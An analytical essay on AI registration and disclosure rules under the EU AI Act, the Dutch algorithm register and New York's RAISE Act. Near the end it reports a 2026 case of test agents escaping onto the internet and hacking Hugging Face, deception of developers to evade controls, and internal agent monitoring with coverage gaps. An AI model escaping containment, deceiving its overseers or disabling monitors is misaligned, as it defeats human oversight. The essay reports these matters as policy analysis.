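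A public body that uses someone else's high-risk system must also select the provider's entry and register its own use. It adds summaries of its assessments of the system's effects on people's rights and privacy. Private users do not have to register. Suppose a company called Larch builds a recruitment tool, Sorrel, on top of Heron. A job applicant could look up Sorrel in the database but could not find out which private employers use it.

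The table compares three kinds of entry, using the field list in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* and the exceptions in Article 49.

| Field | High-risk system, public entry | High-risk police or border system, restricted entry | System its provider judges not high-risk, public entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's name, address and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name and identifying reference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
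| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data the system uses and how it works, in brief | Yes | No | No |
| Status (on the market, withdrawn or recalled) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate from an outside body, if there is one | Yes | No | No |
| Countries where it is available | Yes | Yes | No, since 2026 |
| Provider's declaration of conformity | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
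| Legal condition for not being high-risk | – | – | Yes |
| Reasons why the condition applies | – | – | No, since 2026 |

An ordinary public entry in the EU database contains much more information than a Chinese one. The instructions for use are probably its most useful part, because they must cover a system's known limits as well as its proper use.

Larch would write nearly all of Sorrel's entry itself. In the declaration of conformity, a provider states that its own system meets the Act's requirements. Outside bodies certify some systems, mainly biometric ones, but most providers of Annex III systems assess their own, so the certificate field will usually be empty. Neither Article 49 nor Article 71, which sets up the database, requires an official to check an entry before it appears.

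The database has no field for the general-purpose model a system runs on. A web link connects a public body's entry to the provider's entry, but nothing connects the provider's entry to the model. If officials discovered a serious flaw in Heron, they could not search the database for the products built on it. China already requires apps to name the model they use. A European entry could do the same with one more line giving Heron's identifier, although some providers would object that their choice of supplier is a commercial secret.

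The database also holds the names and contact details of the people responsible for each registration. Article 71 makes ordinary entries public and does not exempt these details. A role and a general contact line would serve most readers just as well.

Providers must keep their entries up to date, but Annex VIII sets no timetable for reviewing them. The 2024 proposal for a US registry was stricter because it included half-yearly reviews.

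### Police, border and infrastructure systems

The database has a secure section, closed to the public, for biometric and other Annex III systems that providers supply for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these uses have access. Each country must give that supervision to its data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions.

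A restricted entry contains less information than a public one, even though it is confidential. It leaves out the data the system uses, how the system works, any certificate and the instructions for use. When a police force registers its use of a system, the entry also omits the summaries of the force's rights and privacy assessments.

Lawmakers probably wanted the database to be an index rather than an archive. A supervisor can use the restricted section to learn that a system exists and who provides it, then ask the provider for the rest. Under Article 74, supervisors can get full access to the documentation and the training and testing data, as far as their work requires it. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks haven't settled the question. An intruder who copied the index would learn which systems the police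 have, which is harmful in itself, but not how to evade them.

The public cannot see that these restricted entries exist. By contrast, the FDA leaves a blank block where it removes a passage, and the EPA publishes a generic name for a secret chemical, so readers know that something has been withheld. Articles 49 and 71 don't require the Commission to publish the number of restricted entries. An annual count for each country would reveal nothing useful to a suspect, and it would let a national parliament ask why its police had registered far fewer systems than a neighbouring country's.

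Companies that test a high-risk system in real conditions before launch must register the test as well. Only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities that enforce product rules can see that entry, unless the company agrees to make it public. This protects unreleased products, much as the FDA's rule on pending applications does.

Providers of systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies, register them at national level instead of in the European database. Article 49 covers this in one sentence, which doesn't list any fields or settle whether the public may read the national registers. Keeping the lists separate improves security, because no single theft would expose the software behind every country's power grid. However, a provider selling across Europe may have to fill in many different forms.

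### Systems that providers judge not high-risk

Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Larch might sell a second tool that converts CVs into a standard layout without ranking anyone. Larch itself would decide whether the exemption applied.

The original Act required providers to register these systems too, and to explain their decision. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty as part of a package to simplify the Act. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company with a harmless product would no longer have to file in a database meant for risky ones. But a company that wrongly judged its product harmless would also be missing from the database, and officials would have no list from which to pick cases to check.

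Lawmakers kept the duty but shortened the form. Negotiators reached a compromise on 6 May 2026, and member states' representatives confirmed it a week later, according to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. They wanted to cut costs and make the duty proportionate, since these systems should pose no significant risk, but they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They also wrote that providers must still document their assessment before launch and that national authorities should be able to request it.

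The European Union deleted two of the form's nine fields. One was the list of countries where the system is available, so a reader in Portugal can no longer tell from an entry whether the system is on sale there. The other was a short summary of the grounds for judging the system not high-risk. An entry for Larch's second tool would still give the legal condition, but not the reason the tool met it.

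Removing the summary saves the provider very little work, because it still has to write the full assessment. It may save more in lawyers' fees, since a company will want advice before it publishes a legal argument that competitors and claimants can quote. But the removal makes it harder for outsiders to check the provider's reasoning. A trade union that knew how employers really used the tool could have compared that use with Larch's published reasons, but now it has to persuade an authority to ask for the assessment. The EPA's many rejections of confidentiality claims suggest that regulators should not accept such claims without support, though the EPA was dealing with a different kind of claim.

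Even after the amendment, Article 49 requires providers of restricted systems to fill in the country field that lawmakers removed from Annex VIII.

### When registration starts

The same regulation postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems with Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Only the earlier date matters for the database, because it includes AI in a regulated product only if the product also has an Annex III use.

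Neither date formally applies to registration, because the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI and the registration duty, Article 49, is in Section 5. But Section 1 defines high-risk systems, and a company can hardly have to register one before that definition applies. In practice, the duty will probably begin in December 2027.

Even then the database will have gaps. The Act exempts a system that was on the market before the rules applied, unless its provider later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. If Larch launched Sorrel in November 2027 and never changed its design significantly, it might never have to register. A job applicant who couldn't find Sorrel in the database would not know whether it was exempt or Larch was breaking the law. A public list of exempt older systems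 would help the applicant tell. Publishing the launch date of every registered system would not help, because Sorrel would have no entry.

### The file on a general-purpose model

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and update it. The minimum contents, set out in Annex XI, include:

- the tasks the model is meant for, its release date and its licence
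- its architecture and number of parameters
- the training methods and main design choices, with the reasons for them
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer obtained and filtered it
- the training compute and training time
- the energy the model consumed, which the developer may estimate.

This record is close to the one McKernon and colleagues proposed for the United States, but it also includes the sources of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also describe their evaluations and any attempts to make the model misbehave. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt from the documentation duty, unless the model is among the most capable.

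The main difference from a registry is that the developer keeps the file. Alder Reach hands over Heron's documentation when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority asks for it. Officials don't have to store or guard files they aren't using, and an intruder could steal less from them. But officials can't search across every developer's figures, and a developer that receives a request could alter its file before sending it. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, which should make such changes easier to detect.

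Officials do receive one filing automatically. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold, has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and include the information needed to show this. Heron took 2.4 × 10^26 operations, so it would have passed the threshold when its training was about 4% complete. Alder Reach would have known earlier, from its plans, that the model would pass it.

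The Commission would therefore learn about Heron well before launch, whereas the 2024 US proposal would have let Alder Reach wait until just before offering it to the public. A model that a developer never intended to offer in Europe would probably be exempt from both, because the Act's duties apply to developers that place models on the European market.

Alder Reach could also argue that Heron poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejected the argument, the stricter rules would apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This power makes the threshold much less brittle. The developer may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

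### What the public learns about models

Although the models have no public entries, some information about them is publicly available in several documents, most of them on developers' own websites.

| Document | Who reads it in full | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Those businesses | Nothing |
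| Notice that a model has passed 10^25 operations | Commission | The model's place on a list |
| Model report under the Code of Practice | AI Office | A summary, if one is needed |
| Summary of training data | Everyone | The whole summary |

Of these, the model report is the most informative about safety. In it, a developer that has signed the relevant chapter of the Code describes the model, the risks it examined, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office receives the report around the time of launch. The developer publishes a summary only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may omit from it anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

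The word "necessary" gives developers considerable discretion. Readers also can't tell from a summary alone what has been left out, whereas US state laws let developers redact the safety documents they must publish, so readers may see that a passage is missing. The AI Office could compensate by comparing each summary with the full report and announcing whether the summary was fair, without disclosing any confidential text.

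The training data summary is compulsory for every general-purpose model, including open-source ones. It must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the AI Office's template. Developers must list the main kinds of source, the names of large public datasets and the web domains from which they took the most text or images, but they need not list individual works. Heron's summary would be less detailed than the exact list of 61 sources but more specific than a reference to "web crawling". The owner of a large website could learn from it whether Alder Reach had used the site, though a novelist would probably learn nothing about a particular book.

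Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. The article sets no deadline for the first list and doesn't specify what information it must include about each model. The Commission must respect trade secrets, so a developer could have grounds to ask for a delay if its model's existence is still confidential.

Such a list would work much like the public search tool in the 2024 proposal. A business could confirm that Heron was on the list and infer that its training compute very likely exceeded 10^25 operations, but would learn nothing more about the compute. A model might be missing because it was too small, because its developer had persuaded the Commission that it was safe enough, or because its developer had never sent a notice. The Act doesn't require buyers to check the list, so these ambiguities would matter less than in the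 US proposal.

### The confidentiality duty and its limits

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities, certification bodies and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, in the files they obtain. They must also protect inspections, legal proceedings and national security. They may request only the information they strictly need, and must secure it against intruders and delete it once they no longer need it.

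As extra protection, police and migration authorities that build their own high-risk systems keep the technical documentation on their own premises. Supervisors with the right security clearance can see it or obtain a copy on request.

Unlike US chemical law, Article 78 sets no date on which confidentiality expires, but it requires authorities to delete the files. Deletion is safer if the main danger is a leak, but after an accident, the government may no longer have a copy of what a developer told officials five years earlier. A registry could keep a hash of each deleted file. If the developer later produced the document, anyone with the hash could confirm that it was the same one.

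Officials can still share confidential files with one another. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documents through the market surveillance authorities when their work requires it. Before 2016, the US Environmental Protection Agency had much less freedom to share filings.

The 2026 amendment also put the AI Office in a better position to check claims. The office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If Alder Reach sold its own recruitment tool based on Heron, the same officials could read the tool's public entry and the model's confidential file, and notice any contradictions. For such systems, officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order access to the system and appoint outside experts. They can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses.

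The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies in these cases, including the parties' names and any penalties, while protecting confidential information. The public will learn about proven violations even if the evidence stays confidential. But the published decisions cover only the cases that officials pursued, so readers won't know how many files officials opened or how many they never requested.

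### How complete is a register that its users fill in?

The European database is too new to show whether organisations will register everything they should. The Netherlands has run a public register of government algorithms since 2022, and Dutch auditors have compared it with a separate inventory. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) says the government introduced the register after a childcare benefits scandal in which algorithms helped identify suspected fraudsters and officials wrongly accused thousands of people.

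The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 central government organisations whose work affects citizens and businesses to list the AI systems they used, were trying out, or had tried and stopped within the past five years. The survey excluded military and national security systems, and officials' personal use of tools such as ChatGPT. All 70 replied, and the auditors interviewed 11 of them in more depth. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) is the full report in Dutch, and *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) summarises the study in English.

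The organisations listed 433 systems, of which only 22, or 5%, were in the public register. This is not a compliance rate, because organisations did not have to register every system, and the government's deadline for registering those with a significant impact was still more than a year away. Only 120 of the 433 systems were in use. Another 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and the status of five was unknown. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register would have covered 18% of those in use, which is still low.

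In written questions, members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, soon misdescribed the 5% figure as the share of high-risk systems in the register. The auditors had calculated it from all the systems on their list, whatever the risk.

The auditors' findings on risk ratings bear more directly on the European database. Of the 287 systems in use or under trial, the organisations rated 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and did not know the rating of the other 42. The auditors warned that organisations had an incentive to choose a low rating, because high-risk systems will have to meet strict requirements. Three organisations put systems for comparing fingerprints into three different categories. These ratings could all be correct, because the organisations may have used the systems for different purposes, which can justify different ratings under the Act. But the differences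 show why a reader would want to see the reasons for each rating, which lawmakers have just removed from the form.

The register has since grown, reaching 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 and 1,000 by September, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament. These totals include simple rule-based programs as well as AI, so they can't be compared with the auditors' 433. The growth is also weak evidence of completeness, because nobody knows how many algorithms should be registered.

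Central government bodies agreed to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, though the Dutch government (2025) acknowledged that August that the work was not yet finished. In the September letter, the responsible minister decided against a legal duty to register for the time being. He instead asked the government's internal auditors to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

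More than a year later, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on a news site for local government, still described registrations as incomplete and bought-in algorithms as a blind spot. There were signs of the second problem in the 2024 audit. Organisations had bought 83 of the 287 current systems, and one organisation told the auditors that it could now easily acquire AI without knowing, because so much ordinary software includes it.

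The European database may do better on bought-in systems, because the supplier has to register the product before selling it. A town council could search for its software by name and find out that it was high-risk. The two kinds of register have different purposes, according to the Dutch data protection authority, cited in Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. The European one mainly covers products on the market, while the Dutch one shows which algorithms an organisation uses, including many that aren't high-risk AI. A citizen who wants to know how the council reached a decision needs the kind of information in the Dutch register.

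A comparison with the Dutch register may be too pessimistic, because companies that ignore the European duty can be fined, while Dutch public bodies faced no such fines over their register. But the Dutch bodies also had few trade secrets to protect and a government urging them to publish, and their register still had large gaps.

Officials could use the audit's method on a model registry too, comparing its entries with a second list, such as cloud companies' records of large training runs or the models named in public contracts. They should get this second list from someone other than the developers. The Dutch auditors relied on what the organisations reported and did not check it, so a system that an organisation had forgotten, or preferred not to mention, would be missing from both lists.

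## New York's register of large frontier developers

New York's law on frontier models takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a register of the largest companies that develop them. Each company must give its names, offices, owners and contact people. The company does not have to mention any model, so registering takes far less work than a Chinese or European filing.

The rules are in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, reproduced in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The section is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. In a memorandum she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*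 (2026). She signed the amended version, which closely follows California's SB 53, in March 2026.

### Who must file

A company must register if it exceeds thresholds for both compute and revenue. The bill text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

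The fictional Alder Reach meets the compute test because Heron 2.1 took 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train. If the company had revenue of $450 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it would not have to register until 1 January 2028. The revenue test also doesn't count investment. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train one of the world's most capable models without having to register, as long as its revenue stayed low.

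Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current filing and has paid its fee. "Deploying" means making the model available to others, so the bans on developing and operating also cover models that a company keeps for itself. The 2024 proposal for a national registry left such models out. An unreleased model trained and run entirely in Texas would not require a company to register in New York. Most companies of this size would have to register anyway, because they also offer a frontier model to New Yorkers.

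### What a filing contains

The company files a disclosure statement. This is what Alder Reach's might contain:

| Item | Alder Reach's statement | Will it be on the public list? |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Alder Reach, Inc.; also trades as Heron AI | Yes, at least the company's main name |
| Addresses | Head office in Denver; sales office in Manhattan | The law doesn't specify |
| Owners | A founder with 31%; two funds with 12% and 7%; a former investor that sold a 6% stake in 2024 | The law doesn't specify |
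| Contacts | Names and contact details of three people who can answer officials' questions | No |

A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange must list only owners with 50% or more, and many have no such owner. The difference makes some sense because federal rules already require most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's shares to report their stakes publicly, while there is often no public source for who owns a private company.

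The developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the information in it changes materially or a frontier model changes owners. These triggers fit a register of companies better than a register of models. Alder Reach might have to renew if it opened an office in Buffalo, because the statement lists every office in the state, but releasing a model ten times as capable as Heron would change nothing in the statement. The statement also need not name any models, so officials couldn't tell from it that one had changed owners.

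Filing takes little work because the register lists developers rather than models. A company with thirty models fills in the same form as a company with one, and does not have to decide when a changed model counts as a new version. Ten developers would send the state an average of five routine renewals a year.

Large developers may spend more on the fee than on the paperwork. The Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers, will divide the cost of administering the act among them in "pro rata shares." The act doesn't specify whether these shares depend on revenue. If the work cost $6 million a year and eight developers split it equally, each would pay $750,000. If a ninth registered, the share would fall to about $667,000, so registered companies have a modest financial reason to report a rival that should also be registered.

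### What the public can see

The law requires the department's new AI office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. The list may not include the three contacts. Section 1428 does not require or forbid the office to publish the rest of the statement, and the state does not appear to have announced whether it will publish the information about owners.

Even if the office leaves owners off the list, a journalist could request Alder Reach's statement under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The RAISE Act exempts some safety reports from that law but does not mention disclosure statements. To withhold the owners' names, the office would need one of the Freedom of Information Law's general exemptions, such as those for personal privacy and for commercial information that could help a competitor. The privacy exemption would be hard to apply to a large fund, though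 it might cover an individual investor. Labelling each field on the form public or confidential would settle this in advance.

There is a good case for publishing the owners' names, at least when the owners are companies or funds. The names would not help anyone steal or misuse a model, and customers may want to know whether a competitor or a foreign government has a stake in their supplier. Some investors keep their holdings private for business reasons, but if they knew about the rule in advance, they could decide whether to buy 5%.

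The larger limitation is that the register lists companies, not models. If the hospital that wanted to use Wren found Wren's developer in the register, it would learn only that the company had sent in a form. The hospital could not tell whether Wren itself was above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, because the developer might have one model above it and twenty below. If the company was missing, it might have too little revenue, have no model above the threshold, or be breaking the law.

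New York does not tell buyers to check the list, so the hospital takes no obvious risk by guessing. The penalty clause is worded a little carelessly. It applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but the act never defines "large frontier model", and a hospital that runs a model on its own computers could be said to operate it. However, the daily fine is for failing to file a statement that section 1428 requires, and that section requires one only from large developers.

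Information about individual models is available on developers' own websites. A developer must publish a report there before or when it releases a new frontier model, giving the release date, the intended uses, the languages and types of output the model supports, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments, though they may redact sensitive passages. The public list could link to these reports, so that a buyer could go directly from a company's name to its models. This may not need a new law, because section 1428 allows the office to prescribe the form and to require further information. A developer might object that the legislature meant its list of contents to be complete, but it would have little reason to contest the inclusion of a web address it already has to publish.

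### The new office and its portal

Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026. Spangler (2026) reported in Newsday's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office's first full-time employee arrived only in September. Seven weeks later, on 10 November, DIGIT opened the online portal where companies register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers then had 52 days to register before the law took effect.

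In its announcement, the state did not name the companies it expected to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The press assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would be among them. The act lets the office make rules, but the office does not appear to have issued any since the portal opened. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that a state spokesperson declined to detail how the state would act against companies that failed to register.

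A small office can probably manage the register, because the facts are simple and there are few filers. Company names and addresses are easy to compare with corporate records, and anyone who reads the list will notice if a famous developer is missing. Less famous developers that don't file are harder to catch, because outsiders can only estimate how much compute a company used and private companies don't usually publish their revenue. DIGIT would need a second list to find them, which section 1428 doesn't provide.

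On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched a research centre at SUNY Binghamton, a state university, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. Chip Dispatch reports that the centre will test advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how each company manages catastrophic risks. If that works as planned, the state will have the expertise to judge whether a framework is technically sound.

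### The price of not filing

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Fines for a full year would total $365,000, about 0.07% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. The 2024 proposal mentioned the European maximum of 4% of turnover, which would be $20 million for a company at that threshold.

Staying off the register doesn't save a company the fee, because DIGIT can also collect the assessments it should have paid. The company could mainly gain secrecy. A private developer that doesn't want to name an investor might consider that worth paying $365,000 a year in penalties.

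The same daily fine applies to a company that files false information and fails to correct it. Section 1428 doesn't specify whether the days run from the false filing or from when officials point out the error. Under the second reading, a developer could hide an owner for two years, correct the filing when officials noticed, and pay almost nothing.

The state attorney general can seek much larger penalties in court, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, misleads people about catastrophic risk, does not report a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework. A disclosure statement is arguably a required document, and the fines in section 1428 come on top of any others in the act. If a court agreed, a year without registering could cost up to $1.365 million, or 0.27% of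 the revenue threshold. That is still small, but a public lawsuit by the attorney general could worry customers and investors more than the penalty would.

Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit on 17 November to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and it was still hiring at the time, according to EconoTimes. Private citizens can't sue under the act. The attorney general's penalties cover only large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report serious incidents, but the penalty clause sets no fine if it doesn't.

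### The confidential reports

DIGIT will receive two kinds of safety report that are far more sensitive than the register.

The first concerns "critical safety incidents". Every frontier developer, large or not, must report one within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The short report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

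The act defines reportable incidents narrowly. If someone stole Heron's weights, Alder Reach would have to report the theft under this rule only if it led to death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to a loss of control over a model. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

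An incident in July 2026 shows how much room for argument this leaves. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found a way to communicate with one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, as Narayan describes. If New York's law had been in force, OpenAI could have argued that nobody was hurt and that the behaviour arose during a test. Officials could have replied that the test was meant to measure hacking, not escape, but they would still have had to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

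The second kind of report could fill part of this gap. Every three months, or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts, a large developer must send a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release. But the developer writes the summary, and on a quarterly schedule officials might not learn until January about a problem its staff found in October.

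Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so DIGIT can compare a company's account with someone else's. An employee could report an incident this way if a manager decided not to. Under the act, officials "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's, although a public report could be the only sign that a developer had not reported an incident.

Both kinds of report are exempt from the Freedom of Information Law, and the exemption has no expiry date. Bot Mutiny's main complaint is that companies must report disasters but the public cannot read the reports. From January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. The act does not expressly require the office to publish it.

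Confidentiality makes sense in the first days after an incident. A report written within 72 hours will contain mistakes and may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. A developer that expected immediate publication would also have a strong reason to decide that an event did not qualify. These concerns no longer apply two years later, when the company has repaired the flaw and retired the model. Each report could become public on a set date unless the developer justified an extension, similar to the current US rule for confidential claims about chemicals. In the meantime, publishing reports anonymously may not work well. If there are only ten developers and two incidents in a year, readers will guess the names, or officials will have to remove so much detail that readers learn very little.

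### Sharing reports with other states

Officials in Ohio will not automatically receive New York's reports, even though a dangerous model is equally dangerous in both states. Narayan suggests sending the reports over a platform for financial regulation, which suits DIGIT because it is already part of a financial regulator. The idea also fits the risk that concerns him most, that companies run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In such cases, other states have no product to examine.

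The RAISE Act already lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, so New York would not need a new law to share them. The act also directs DIGIT to consider sending them to the attorney general. When DIGIT shares a report, it may take into account trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

The act also exempts shared reports from disclosure, but only under New York's records law. If DIGIT sent a report to another state, a journalist there could request it under that state's law, which might have no matching exemption. DIGIT would first have to get a binding promise of confidentiality, which some states may be unable to give. It could instead send most states a short notice that an incident had occurred, with a reference number, and send the full report only to those with adequate legal protection.

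Sharing information could also expose discrepancies, as it did when Illinois officials read federal chemical filings. California already requires incident reports from frontier developers, so it and New York could compare what the same company told each of them.

### Complaints about a patchwork

Companies' main worry about state AI laws is having to follow many different ones. Chip Dispatch describes the result as a patchwork, citing incident-reporting deadlines of 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027 and adds independent audits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues instead that New York's RAISE Act harmonises with California's law.

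Carnegie is closer to the truth about the expensive part of compliance, because a developer can write one safety framework and one report on each model and use them in both states. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company that meets New York's will have a draft ready twelve days before California's. The act lets DIGIT accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule if the developer sends the state a copy. It has no such arrangement for registration, but the form has so few fields that one is hardly necessary.

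Some of the industry welcomed the plan for DIGIT. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, called it a "clear, consistent framework" in January 2026. The group made the statement before companies knew their share of the office's costs, and the statement may reflect its view of the governor's wider technology programme more than its view of the register.

### Federal bills that could override the law

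President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the original act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Such an order does not cancel a state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a challenge to the act would need further action by a federal agency or a court case, perhaps for obstructing interstate trade. It advises companies to assume that New York's requirements still apply.

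Congress could override the act directly. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would set up a federal framework and, for three years after it passed, suspend state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described it. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect, so companies cannot count on the draft to spare them the first registration.

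It is also unclear how much of section 1428 the draft would suspend. The section requires a filing from companies that develop, deploy or operate frontier models. New York could argue that it was regulating the sale and use of models in the state, and that Alder Reach still had to register because New Yorkers used Heron. Alder Reach could answer that the register applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model, so it regulates development whatever the section's wording. If Alder Reach won, the public list might disappear for three years unless the federal framework included one.

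## Redacted safety reports and an outside reader

New York's register will contain almost nothing about the models themselves. The safety information is in documents that developers write, redact and publish on their own websites. California and New York have the same rule on what developers may remove from these documents. California's is part of SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's is section 1421 of the General Business Law, which takes effect on the same day as the register.

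Under N.Y. General Business Law's *Transparency requirements*, a developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the removed text for five years.

Suppose the fictional Alder Reach removes a paragraph about Heron's two open security flaws. It could put a note in the gap: "Details of two unrepaired weaknesses removed to protect our cybersecurity." If the number of flaws would itself help a thief, the note could be vaguer.

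Under section 1421, the developer decides what to remove, writes the explanation, and doesn't have to send the removed text to anyone. FDA staff redact drug reviews themselves, and EPA staff rule on many companies' secrecy claims, so in both systems an official has read what the public can't. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in an investigation under section 1421, which is probably why developers must keep it.

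### What the public gets in full and in summary

| Information | Who must publish it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date | Every frontier developer | The facts themselves |
| Languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | The facts themselves |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results | Large developers | A summary |
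| The extent to which outside evaluators took part | Large developers | A summary |
| Other steps taken under the safety framework | Large developers | A summary |
| The safety framework | Large developers | The document, with any redactions |
| Size, training compute, training data and architecture | Nobody | Nothing |

The redaction rule covers the whole report, so in theory a developer could also redact the facts in the first two rows. But it would struggle to show that the release date of a model already on sale was a trade secret.

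The summaries are a bigger gap, because a developer that leaves an awkward test result out of one has arguably not redacted anything, and so doesn't have to note or justify the omission. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives some protection, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A developer can comply with little extra work by putting the required facts in a system card, the document that many AI companies already publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. But a buyer may have to search a very long document for one line about permitted uses. A registry could ask for the same facts on a short form.

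Neither state makes developers publish the facts they are least willing to disclose, such as training data and compute. Willingness varies widely, though. Scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index ranged from 95 out of 100 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM evidently can publish most of what the index covers, although its models are well behind the frontier, so rivals have less to learn from them. The index also awards points for disclosures without verifying them.

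### What the withheld examples showed

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has read confidential material behind several safety reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its reviews give outsiders an unusual chance to see what redaction removes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a private version and a redacted public one. It considers, among other dangers, whether Anthropic's own models might act against the company's intentions, and it describes the software that monitors AI agents inside the company. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that covered the report for security professionals, roughly half of the text the agents process passes through one of the monitors at some point, and human researchers look at about 50 suspicious cases a week. The public version says that monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple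 ways to disable it.

Anthropic described those weaknesses only in the private version, to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. The concern about training data has no equivalent in the drug or chemical registers. If a description of how to switch off the monitoring were online, a later model might learn it during training.

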